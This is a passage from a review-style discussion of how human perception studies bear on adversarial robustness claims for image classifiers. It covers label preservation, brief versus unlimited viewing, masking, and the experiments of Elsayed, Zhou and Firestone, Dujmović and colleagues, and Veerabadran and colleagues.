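None of the six attacks produced images that scored close to real photographs. The least noticeable, AdvPP, uses an image generator to make its changes. Its images averaged −0.52, while real photographs in the same experiment averaged 0.59, a gap of 1.1 points. The most noticeable, Natural Color Fool, recolours parts of the picture and left a gap of 2.7 points. It also fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of images, compared with 8% for AdvPP.

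The ratings of real photographs also varied between experiments. They averaged between 0.9 and 1.03 in the experiments on four of the attacks, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP and 0.72 alongside ACA, another attack based on an image generator. Participants who saw more convincing alterations apparently began to doubt untouched photographs too. A detection study therefore needs untouched pictures in every session, because the ratings of altered images are hard to interpret without them.

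Participants rated only how real the images looked, so the experiment does not test the first condition, that people's labels stay the same. This gap matters for attacks such as ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. People may no longer give some of those images their original label.

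### Does an unnoticed change preserve the label?

The argument that people have no reason to give different labels to two pictures they cannot tell apart depends on what "cannot tell apart" means.

In Fazlija and colleagues' experiment, viewers judge each image without seeing its original, so a change can easily go unnoticed and still alter the label. If an editor changes a printed 91 to 97 in matching type, or seamlessly replaces a cat with a dog, a viewer who sees only the result has no reason to suspect it. So if "unnoticed" means that an image looks authentic when seen alone, it provides no evidence that the label is the same, and a definition like the one Fazlija and colleagues use needs its separate condition on labels.

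The argument is much stronger if viewers can compare both pictures directly. Suppose people cannot distinguish picture A from picture B by any comparison, so d′ is exactly 0. If they answered "duck" more often for A than for B, anyone who saw a duck could guess A and be right more often than not, which contradicts the assumption. Perfectly indistinguishable pictures must therefore receive the same labels at the same rates.

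Experiments can show that d′ is small, but never that it is exactly 0, and near the boundary between two categories a small difference can change the majority label. Suppose 51% of viewers call picture A a duck and 49% call picture B a duck. The majority label has changed, but the corresponding d′ is only 0.05. In a forced choice about which picture looks more like a duck, viewers would be right about 51% of the time, so in practice nobody would notice the difference.

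If every picture has exactly one label, there must be pairs of pictures that have different labels even though viewers don't notice the difference between them. For example, a series of drawings could turn a duck into a rabbit in steps too small for anyone to notice. The first drawing is a duck and the last is a rabbit, so the label has to change at one of those steps. Some pairs therefore belong in the "unnoticed but changed" cell of the table, at least when the label is the majority answer.

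Suitable images for an experiment already exist. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) reports a labelling task in which 20 participants each made 300 forced choices between "duck" and "rabbit" for ambiguous images, and another 20 did the same for elephants and rabbits. The task measures where people draw the boundary between the two labels. The experiment would also need a detection test to measure whether people can tell apart neighbouring images on either side of that boundary.

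A perturbation that is hard to detect is much less likely to change viewers' answers when the picture is far from a category boundary. Suppose 98% of viewers call a photograph a cat, and a perturbation with a d′ of 0.5 pushes it directly towards "dog". If viewers rely on the same normally distributed evidence in both tasks, about 94% will still answer "cat". Low detectability is therefore good evidence of an unchanged label only when people agreed strongly about the original.

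The converse, that a change which preserves the label must be imperceptible, is false for most of the speckled digits. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) give a more dramatic example in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, where they altered a picture of a volcano until a classifier labelled it "goldfish". The altered picture has a darker sky, erupting lava and a new outcrop of rock in the foreground. Anyone who compared the two pictures would notice these changes, but the altered one still shows a volcano. A high detection rate is therefore not evidence that the label has changed.

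### People as a filter

Alterations as large as the volcano's need some other check on the label, and Dunn and colleagues had people do the checking. They made images with a generative network and altered them by adjusting the network's internal values. Adjusting the early layers changes coarse features such as shapes and backgrounds, while adjusting later layers changes textures and edges. For each image, they searched for a small adjustment that made a classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance.

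Five judges then voted in two rounds. In the first, they decided whether the original image showed its intended class, and Dunn and colleagues discarded the image if the majority said no. In the second, the judges who had said yes saw the altered version beside the original and chose one of four descriptions: it showed the intended class, it showed something else, it was unclear, or it showed nothing meaningful. If the majority no longer saw the intended class, the attack counted as a failure.

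In the first round, the judges examined about 192 unaltered images on average for each combination of classifier and type of change. They rejected about 53, or more than a quarter, because the generator had not produced a recognisable example of the class. Without that vote, many of the generator's mistakes would have been counted as the classifier's.

Training classifiers to resist small pixel perturbations apparently made them more vulnerable to large changes in shape and background. In the experiment, two ordinary classifiers gave the wrong label only after coarse changes averaging 89 and 97 in size, while two with this training did so after changes averaging 33 and 29. A test limited to a small pixel budget could not have revealed this vulnerability.

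Dunn and colleagues also consider replacing the judges with a limit on the size of the adjustment. A strict limit excludes most changes that alter the class, but also many that people would accept, and loosening it lets in more of both. Human votes avoid this compromise. But the judges saw only images on which the classifier had changed its answer, so, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, they could not find invariance errors.

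### Requirements based on human performance

Human labels can also determine how much change a model should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a vision system should tolerate any change that doesn't affect people's performance on the same task. To measure how much change people tolerate, the researchers showed about 2,000 online participants each image for 200 milliseconds and had them answer "car" or "not car".

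The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast. For each kind, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet and had five people judge every image, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw more than one version of the same photograph.

They measured the size of each change on a scale from 0 to 1, using a formula that estimates how much visual information the altered image has lost. They then looked for the point where human performance dropped significantly. For frost, people's accuracy showed no significant drop up to 0.84, and the consistency of their answers between original and altered images showed none up to 0.91. For random colour changes, both limits were 0.48. These ranges include plainly visible changes, so the resulting requirements cover many of the changes that people notice without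 giving a different answer, which small pixel budgets leave out.

Hu and colleagues turned each limit into a requirement. A model's accuracy within the first range must not fall below its accuracy on the original images, and its answers within the second must stay as consistent as they are under minimal changes. They tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The failures varied in size, from a standard ImageNet classifier whose accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.1% under frost to a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast.

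Part of this result comes from a difference in the burden of proof. Hu and colleagues assume people are unaffected unless the data show a significant drop in performance, but assume a model is affected unless the data show, with 95% confidence, that its performance has not dropped. A half-point loss is enough to fail a model but could easily go undetected in people. With fewer participants, a drop in human performance would be harder to detect, so the tolerated range would tend to widen and the requirement on models would become stricter. An equivalence test like Fazlija and colleagues' would correct this by counting a change as tolerated only if the data showed that human performance had stayed within a stated margin.

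The limits also apply only to the kind of image participants saw. On CIFAR-10's small images, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying a limit from one set of images to another.

Their scale also assumes that an invisible change can't harm recognition, so it assigns a size of 0 to any change that a separate visibility formula predicts people cannot see. That assumption is safe for clear photographs of cars. But for pictures near a category boundary, the scale would give a size of 0 to a change that switches the majority label, and the consistency requirement would then penalise a model for making the same switch.

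## Judgements made after a brief glance

Hu and colleagues measured their limits with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, while Borji let people look for as long as they wanted. People can give different answers to the same image under these two conditions, so researchers who base robustness claims on human judgement need to report how long the viewers looked.

### Why experimenters limit viewing time

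People with enough time make almost no mistakes on clear photographs, which makes small effects very hard to detect. Suppose a perturbation weakens a viewer's evidence by 0.2 standard deviations in a task with two possible answers. If accuracy on unaltered pictures is 75%, it falls to about 68%, and an experimenter needs about 700 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If accuracy starts at 99.9%, it falls to 99.8%, and the experimenter needs about 27,000 trials per condition for the same chance. Showing pictures very briefly lowers accuracy enough to make the effect measurable.

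Limited viewing is also meant to make people more comparable to neural networks. Most image classifiers are feedforward: signals pass through them in one direction, from the pixels to the answer. The brain's visual areas also use recurrent processing, in which feedback connections carry signals back to earlier stages and lateral connections carry them within a stage. Recurrent processing takes time, so a very short exposure should leave mainly the first feedforward pass. Elsayed and colleagues give this as one reason for brief viewing, and *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) still limits display time to "mimic the feedforward processes" of networks.

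A short exposure also prevents people from looking around the picture. The eyes need about 250 milliseconds (ms) to start moving to a new point (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023, *How hard are computer vision datasets?*), so anyone who sees a picture for less time has time for only one fixation.

### What a mask stops

The brain continues to process a picture after it leaves the screen, so experimenters often show a mask, a high-contrast pattern in the same place, immediately after the picture. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, which suggest that masks generally spare the early response to a picture and suppress the response after about 100 ms. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* describes a study in which feedback reached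 this area of the human brain between 100 and 120 ms after the picture appeared.

Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, tested the effect of masks by recording electrical brain activity from 31 people. Participants saw photographs of 24 objects, each followed by a mask after a gap of either 17 ms or 600 ms. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the object from this activity. From 110 ms after the picture appeared, the classifiers did better when the mask came late. Classifiers trained on one type of trial also did poorly on the other, so the early mask had both weakened the signal and changed how the brain represented the object.

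Xie and colleagues attribute these differences to recurrent processing, but acknowledge that this assumption is "not undoubted". *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* argues against it. Masks suppress a burst of activity when a picture disappears. The burst's timing depends on how long the picture was visible, whereas feedback should follow the picture's appearance by a fixed delay. *Beyond core object recognition* lists three rival explanations of masking. The mask may overtake the picture's signal through a faster channel, interrupt feedback, or inhibit neighbouring cells through lateral connections. Only the last two involve recurrent processing.

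Even if masks do interrupt feedback, they may arrive too late to stop all of it. In Xie and colleagues' recordings, information about the object first appeared about 70 ms after the picture did. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the mask started 63 ms after the picture. If the mask's signal also takes about 70 ms, the mask takes effect about 130 ms after the picture appears. By then the earliest feedback has probably arrived.

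A mask limits viewing time but not response time. Elsayed and colleagues gave participants more than two seconds after the masks to choose an answer, which is long enough to reconsider a first impression. *SATBench* (2022) instead limits response time by having participants answer at a beep that sounds between 500 and 1,500 ms.

### Cats, snakes and cabbages shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples that fool many networks also fool people. They could not compute an attack on the brain directly, as they could on a network, so they designed images to fool ten ImageNet classifiers at once and showed them to people. They added a simulated retina to each classifier, which blurs the image more towards its edges, as the eye does. This stopped the attack from relying on fine detail that participants could not see.

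Elsayed and colleagues used six classes in three pairs: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. Each attack pushed a photograph towards the other class in its pair, changing each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. They kept only the images that fooled all ten classifiers. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that they had not used to make the images. They also removed photographs that people could classify by overall colour, such as those with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs.

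Thirty-eight people took part, each completing between 140 and 950 trials. In each trial, the participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw a picture for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions) and then saw ten random black-and-white masks for 20 ms each. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". A light sensor confirmed that exposure times were accurate to within 4 ms.

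The experiment had four conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Image | An unperturbed photograph | How often people make mistakes simply because they see the picture so briefly |
| Adv | A photograph perturbed towards the other class in the pair | Whether the attack causes additional mistakes |
| Flip | The same kind of photograph, with its perturbation turned upside down | Whether any noise of the same strength would cause as many mistakes |
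| False | A photograph of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes | Whether the attack steers people towards a particular answer |

The flip condition rules out the explanation that people make mistakes because noise degrades the picture. But a perturbation turned upside down no longer lines up with the object. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their attacks often disrupted the object's edges, which a flipped perturbation would mostly miss. An attack on a picture of a cat could therefore cause more mistakes than its flipped version just by hiding the cat, without making it look like a dog.

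The false condition avoids this problem because an airplane has no cat or dog features to hide, and neither available answer is correct. If people choose "dog" more often when the airplane has been perturbed towards "dog", the perturbation must have added something that looks dog-like to them. For this condition, Elsayed and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 40 and accepted images that fooled at least seven of the ten classifiers.

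### Results by pair and response time

In the false condition, participants chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. This is the experiment's best evidence that the perturbations contain features that people use, since picture quality alone cannot explain why participants chose one wrong answer more often than the other.

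When the correct answer was available, participants were less accurate on average on attacked pictures than on untouched or flipped ones. The difference from flipped pictures was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The effect also did not appear in every participant:

| Pair | Participants | Less accurate than on untouched pictures | Less accurate than on flipped pictures |
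|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Most participants were tested on more than one pair, which gives 91 comparisons. In 61 of them (67%), the participant did worse on attacked pictures than on flipped ones. If the direction of the perturbation made no difference, this would happen by chance in about half of the comparisons.

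The attacks affected people much less than they affected networks. The two networks that had not been used to make the attacks classified only 6% to 17% of the attacked pictures correctly. In slides for a September 2018 talk, Elsayed concluded that even people with limited time are "much more robust" than machine learning models.

In the false condition, people chose the targeted class significantly more often than chance when they answered quickly, but not when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation had given them a clear impression. Participants chose their own response times, so the result does not show that thinking longer protects people. The slow answers may have come from pictures on which the perturbation had little effect.

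When the correct answer was available, people took longer on average to respond to attacked pictures than to untouched or flipped ones, although only two of these differences were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that cat and dog features in the same picture compete and make people less certain, whereas a picture of an airplane with added dog features contains nothing that supports "cat".

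### Whether unhurried people are robust

Elsayed and colleagues write that their attacks fool people who have limited time but not people who can look as long as they like. They offer two explanations. Unhurried people may be more robust because of feedback and lateral connections in the brain, in which case similar connections might make networks more robust. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations, which an attack computed on feedforward networks would not find.

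The experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct, because nobody designed an attack specifically for people who had time to look. Similarly, testing a network's defence only against attacks designed for other networks does not show how strong it is. The defences that Gilmer and colleagues list looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Even the observation behind both explanations has little support. The published evidence about long viewing comes from an email survey of 13 people about one attacked picture of a spider. When the picture appeared briefly in the main experiment, four of six participants called it a snake, as did one of four who saw the original. None of the 13 people surveyed, who had time to look, called it a snake. The contrast is striking for this picture, but the experiment used hundreds of photographs. If about one in five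 unhurried viewers would say "snake", there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 13 answers.

Elsayed and colleagues also chose their perturbation budget so that unhurried viewers would still name the original class, which makes the pictures poor evidence that unhurried people resist attacks in general. The same paper includes a counterexample, a cat that looks like a dog even on long viewing, and later experiments have found smaller effects without a time limit.

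Tests of recurrent networks also give only limited support to the idea that feedback makes human vision robust. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with 218 people who saw partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled objects for 50 ms. Adding recurrent connections improved the networks' accuracy no more than adding feedforward layers did. Larger recurrent networks also matched the pattern of human confusions less well. These networks have much simpler recurrent connections than the brain, so the results do not rule out a role for feedback in human robustness.

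### What people gain from a longer look

Perturbations are only one source of difficulty. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 24 people recognised computer-generated objects, either upright or rotated into unusual positions. Half the participants saw each object for 40 ms and half for 150 ms, and a mask followed each object. All participants later saw the same pictures without a time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer. They always chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

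| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image classifiers, on average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. At 40 ms, their accuracy on rotated objects was close to that of the five classifiers. Another classifier, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures, which puts networks at a disadvantage. But the five classifiers averaged only 80% even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right. Some newer models that process both images and text handled rotated objects well, with Gemini 1.5 Flash scoring 97.7%.

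Hurried people and the image classifiers had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as EfficientNet, while people did about equally well on the pictures EfficientNet got right and the ones it got wrong. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, but most people did not. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade because their outlines are similar, while networks could use the surface pattern to distinguish them. These differences are evidence against treating a hurried person as a stand-in for a feedforward network, which was one of the reasons for limiting viewing time.

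Ollikka and colleagues suggest several ways extra time might help. People may collect more evidence, since coarse and fine details reach the brain's visual areas at different speeds. Recurrent processing may fill in missing information. People may also move their eyes and combine several glances. Eye movements cannot explain the gain between 40 and 150 ms, because there is no time for them, but they may contribute to the gain at longer viewing times.

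Part of the gain may also come from knowing the options in advance. Ollikka and colleagues showed the two labels together with the picture in the unlimited condition, but only after the picture in the hurried condition. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of viewing time from that of knowing the question in advance. In that study, 153 people answered questions about pictures from ten benchmarks. Each picture appeared either for 80 ms or for as long as the participant wanted, and the question came either before or after the picture.

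| | Question only after the picture | Question also before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **80 ms** | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| **No time limit** | 75.8% | 81.0% |

When viewers were given the question only after seeing the picture, they were 8.8 points more accurate with unlimited viewing time than after a brief glance. Knowing the question in advance added another 5.2 points for viewers with unlimited time, but only 1.8 points for those given a brief glance, who had no time to search the picture.

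Kang and colleagues tested 20 models. Thirteen were more accurate than hurried people who saw the question afterwards, but only six were more accurate than unhurried people who knew it in advance. Among 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind, they found only one that stated a time limit for its human participants. They recommend unhurried viewers who know the question in advance as the standard comparison.

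More time also helps people notice manipulation. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified AI-generated pictures 72% of the time after one second, 77% after five and 82% after 20. A claim that people cannot detect a change therefore also depends on how long they looked, because they may miss changes in one second that they would find in 20.

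### Viewing time as a measure of difficulty

Mayo and colleagues measured how hard an image is to recognize by how long people need to see it. They showed photographs of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for ten seconds, followed by a mask. Participants then had unlimited time to choose the object's name from a list of 50. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half of the participants identified the object correctly.

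The final dataset contains 200,382 judgements of 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took in their homes. Only seven people saw each image at each exposure, so the estimate for any single image is rough. An image that 40% of all viewers would recognise at a given exposure has a 29% chance of passing, which requires at least four of the seven participants to recognise it. Timing was also less reliable online than in the laboratory. Some monitors show a 17 ms image for nearly twice as long, and laboratory participants were only about half as accurate at that exposure as online participants.

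Most images in both collections were easy, and people recognised them after a very short exposure. Given ten seconds, participants in the laboratory recognised nearly everything, including the hardest images. But most models did much worse on hard images than on easy ones.

Minimum viewing time is also related to adversarial robustness. Mayo and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on images it had classified correctly. Much smaller perturbations fooled it on images that people needed longer to recognise. A robust accuracy figure based mostly on easy images may therefore overstate how well a model would withstand perturbations of the same size on harder images.

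Labelling methods can make this problem worse. Mayo and colleagues warn that having several people label images quickly, then keeping only the images they agree on, is likely to remove hard examples. They consider hard images especially important where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in medicine and self-driving cars. Comparing chatbot responses in a hurry carries the same risk of losing hard examples.

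### The driver and the radiologist

Human judgements can supply a robustness claim with either the correct labels or a level of performance for the model to match. Unhurried viewers give better labels, but a fair performance comparison may require people under the same time pressure as the model's users.

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that most drivers who glance at it see a speed limit sign, while anyone who looks longer sees a stop sign. If hurried drivers supplied the label, a self-driving car that failed to stop would count as correct, even though it had made a mistake. The drivers' error rate is still useful for judging whether the car is safer than the people it replaces.

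A 63 ms flash followed by masks is a poor way to measure how often drivers misread signs. A driver usually sees a sign for several seconds while approaching it, can look at it more than once, and sees no mask afterwards. A video shown at driving speed would be closer to the real task. The limits from Hu and colleagues' 200 ms experiment are also better suited to comparing performance than to defining labels. With more time, people could probably recognise a car through heavier frost, so the correct label may stay the same well beyond the point where viewers given 200 ms start to fail.

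A radiologist can usually study a scan at length, enlarge it and return to a suspicious area. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* mentions the requirement that a perturbation be imperceptible to human observers, and the relevant observer is someone with that time and those tools. Time alone may not be enough. Kang and colleagues' participants were unhurried but scored only 60.6% on two-choice questions from a benchmark about small details in large pictures, probably because they could not zoom in. The published human score for the full benchmark is 98.95%.

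Radiologists also work under time pressure, so a hospital may want to know whether a model makes fewer mistakes than its staff do on a busy day. The hospital can test the staff at their normal pace, but it should score both them and the model against a careful, unhurried reading, or against a biopsy where one exists.

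## How the question put to viewers shapes the result

Even with unlimited time, viewers can seem affected or unaffected by the same perturbation, depending on the question they are asked. The speckled digits of Papernot and colleagues are a good example, because two later teams asked people new questions about digits made with the same attack.

### Four questions about the same digits

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, gave 300 people three tasks, none with a time limit. Participants named a single digit, decided whether two pictures showed the same digit, and rated how similar two pictures looked. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told other participants that a machine had misread the digits and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

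| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What digit is this? | 94.2% correct for altered digits, 96.8% for untouched ones |
| Do these two pictures show the same digit? | 97.9% correct when the pair was an altered digit and its original |
| How similar are these pictures, from 0 to 10? | Ratings fell as the perturbation grew, by about 1.8 points over the range tested |
| Which digit did the machine see? | 89% of participants matched the machine more often than by guessing |

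The answers to the first two questions suggest that the perturbations hardly affect people, and the answers to the other two suggest that they do. Harding and colleagues' participants noticed the changes but still read the digits correctly, and larger perturbations did not measurably lower their accuracy.

Participants in Zhou and Firestone's task chose among nine digits that did not include the true one, so even someone who clearly saw a 4 had to pick another digit. The 89% figure therefore shows that the specks contain some hint of the machine's answer, which people can find when they look for it, but not that anyone misread the digit.

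A naming task can reveal a real loss. Harding and colleagues repeated their experiment with 300 new participants, using the method that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on the panda to alter the digits. The changes shifted pixels by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants named 82.7% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 97.8% of the untouched ones.

### Guessing the machine's label

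The digits were used in one of Zhou and Firestone's eight experiments. Half of the experiments used the same 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. One is a golden blob labeled as a bagel. The researchers who first made such images had described some as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Zhou and Firestone wanted to test that description.

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Pictures above chance |
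|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| 48 patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| 48 patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| 48 patterns, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| 8 pictures resembling television static | Which of the eight pictures fits a given label | 81% | 100% |
| 100 perturbed digits | The nine wrong digits | 89% | 73% |
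| 22 photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 computer-generated objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

Participants agreed with the machine about as often when they said what a pattern was as when they guessed the machine's label. The wording made almost no difference because the patterns show no object, so they have no obvious answer that conflicts with the machine's. It matters a great deal for a perturbed 4, where the obvious answer is 4 and the machine's is different.

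Zhou and Firestone explain their results with a distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. A network's label cannot show this difference because the network must pick whichever label fits best, and most of the experiments required people to do the same. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, even though nobody would mistake it for a bagel.

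### How strong the agreement was

The 98% in the first row of the table is the share of participants who chose the machine's label on more than half of their trials, not the average rate of agreement, which was 74% (guessing would give 50%). With 48 options, a participant needs to match the machine on only two of the 48 patterns to score above chance, and about one in four people guessing at random would do so.

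The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) counts only participants whose scores differ from guessing by more than chance would explain. In the first experiment, this lowers the share of participants counted from 98% to 81.2% and the share of pictures from 94% to 85.4%. The post also objects that people who know the machine made a mistake will look for a cause, so their success shows that they can work out why a machine fails, not that they see pictures the way it does.

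The main challenge came from Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They argue that the share of people above chance is a poor measure of how much people and networks agree, and that average agreement is a better one. When participants answered "What is this?" by choosing among all 48 labels, they matched the network on about five of the 48 patterns (10%), where guessing would match about one (2%). Average agreement on the same patterns had been 74% when the only other option was one random label, so neither figure can be interpreted without knowing the options participants had.

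Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments that varied the options and the pictures:

- They took ten of the patterns and replaced the random alternatives with labels that also suited the picture. Agreement fell to only slightly above guessing, although nine of the ten patterns had shown above-chance agreement in Zhou and Firestone's data.
- They swapped a pattern for another that the network also confidently gave the same label. For "tile roof", agreement fell from 75% to about 17%, which was below chance.
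- They tested fooling images made for a network that reads digits. Participants agreed with the network 13.5% of the time for one type of image and 10.4% for another, where guessing gives 10%. They also tended to answer "0" or "1" whatever the picture, which accounts for some of the agreement.
- They selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People still agreed poorly with the networks, so the weak agreement was not just a quirk of one network.

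Firestone, a named reviewer of the paper, replied in comments that the journal published with it. He compared the two measures to two ways of judging a diet, by the average weight lost or by the share of people who lose any. If 95% of dieters lose weight, he argued, the diet is not "totally" ineffective, even if most lose very little. He also objected that Dujmović and colleagues had chosen alternative labels that looked right to them, so it was unsurprising that other people found them attractive too. He accepted that one experiment, with images the team had generated itself, showed agreement at chance level.

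Dujmović and colleagues replied that the description "totally unrecognizable" had meant only that such images can exist, which remains true. They also pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had claimed more than above-chance guessing, including that people "can appreciate deeper features" in the images. Dujmović and colleagues think people make educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour.

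Firestone is right on the narrow claim that people agree with the networks more often than chance, since even the critics' preferred measure shows this on average in all eight experiments. But the result can fall from 75% to 17% when the experimenter swaps one picture for another, so it is poor evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. Most of this dispute also doesn't bear directly on robustness claims, because it concerns fooling images, which have no original label and so can't show whether a perturbation preserves one.

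### Which picture looks more like a cat?

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, even in a forced choice. The alterations in their own pictures were much more visible. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested perturbations closer in size to the panda's and changed the question so that even a very weak effect could show.

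In the main experiments, participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The object in the photograph gave them no reason to prefer either version. The images stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the researchers computed them on six networks at once.

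The team ran three versions of this experiment, each with nearly 400 participants recruited online. Each participant completed 96 trials, plus eight with an obvious answer to screen out people who weren't paying attention.

| The two pictures | How often participants chose the picture that networks found more cat-like (95% confidence interval) | What else might explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to look more or less like a cat to networks | 53% to 55% | The perturbation may simply sharpen or blur the cat |
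| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 55% to 57% | One picture may look more distorted |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 55% to 57% | Participants may interpret an odd question in different ways |

(The experiments also used other classes, such as dogs, birds and bottles, and the percentages average over them and over all four perturbation sizes.)

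The comparison between "cat" and "truck" is the most convincing. Participants judged which of two pictures was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others, and their choices between the same two pictures changed with the question. A general preference for sharper or less distorted pictures could not produce that change. In a separate control experiment for the mirrored perturbations, the unmirrored pictures did look more distorted, but this did not explain participants' choices.

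The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. At the smallest size, a change of at most 2, participants in the "cat" or "truck" type of comparison chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, puts the human bias at this size at 2 to 3 percentage points.

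An effect of 2 percentage points is too small to detect in one person's answers. If each participant's 96 trials were divided equally among the four perturbation sizes, 24 used the smallest, and a 52% rate means about 12.5 predicted choices instead of the 12 expected by chance. An 80% chance of detecting such a bias requires about 4,900 answers, and this experiment collected about 9,300. Participants did not notice the bias either; *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that they typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

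The choice of comparison affected the result even within this study. Veerabadran and colleagues made some perturbations with convolutional networks, which apply small local filters across a picture, and others with self-attention networks, which relate all its parts to one another. In separate tests of the two kinds, participants made the predicted choice 51.5% and 52.5% of the time, which was not a reliable difference. But when participants compared one picture of each kind directly, they chose the self-attention network's picture 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

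None of these numbers has changed since publication. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) only amended picture credits and added three missing references.

### A bias that changes nobody's label

Viewers can show a reliable bias when they compare two images, even if none of them would label either image differently. Suppose 1,000 people see two versions of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Asked which looks more like a cat, 560 choose the first and 440 the second. If the perturbations had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 repetitions. Yet when the same people are asked to write down what each picture shows, all 1,000 write "omelette" both times.

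A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose viewers' impressions of how cat-like a picture is vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. For 56% of people to choose one of two otherwise equal pictures as more cat-like, its average impression needs to be only about 0.21 higher. But to call the omelette a cat, a viewer might need an impression 5 standard deviations above the usual one. Even after an increase of 0.21, the chance of that is below one in a million.

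For a picture near a category boundary, such as an ambiguous drawing of a duck or a rabbit, the same shift could change the majority label. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a 56% preference in a comparison whether the majority label has changed, and has to ask people what the picture shows.

Veerabadran and colleagues asked people in a separate test to classify single pictures. The participants made relatively few errors even at the largest perturbation size in that test, 16, so the perturbations biased comparisons without generally changing labels. Larger perturbations had some effect on labels. When 50 people with no time limit classified cat and dog pictures attacked at a size of 32, they chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of them, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was upside down. Part of that difference may come from perturbations that hid important parts of the animal.

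### Asking for the label

Asking viewers what each picture shows, or whether two pictures show the same digit, tests the premise behind robust error. Asking them to guess a machine's label, or to choose the more cat-like of two pictures, tests only whether people and networks respond to some of the same patterns. Evidence that they do doesn't refute a robustness claim, and a lack of such evidence doesn't support one, because a perturbation could change people's labels in a direction that no network predicts.

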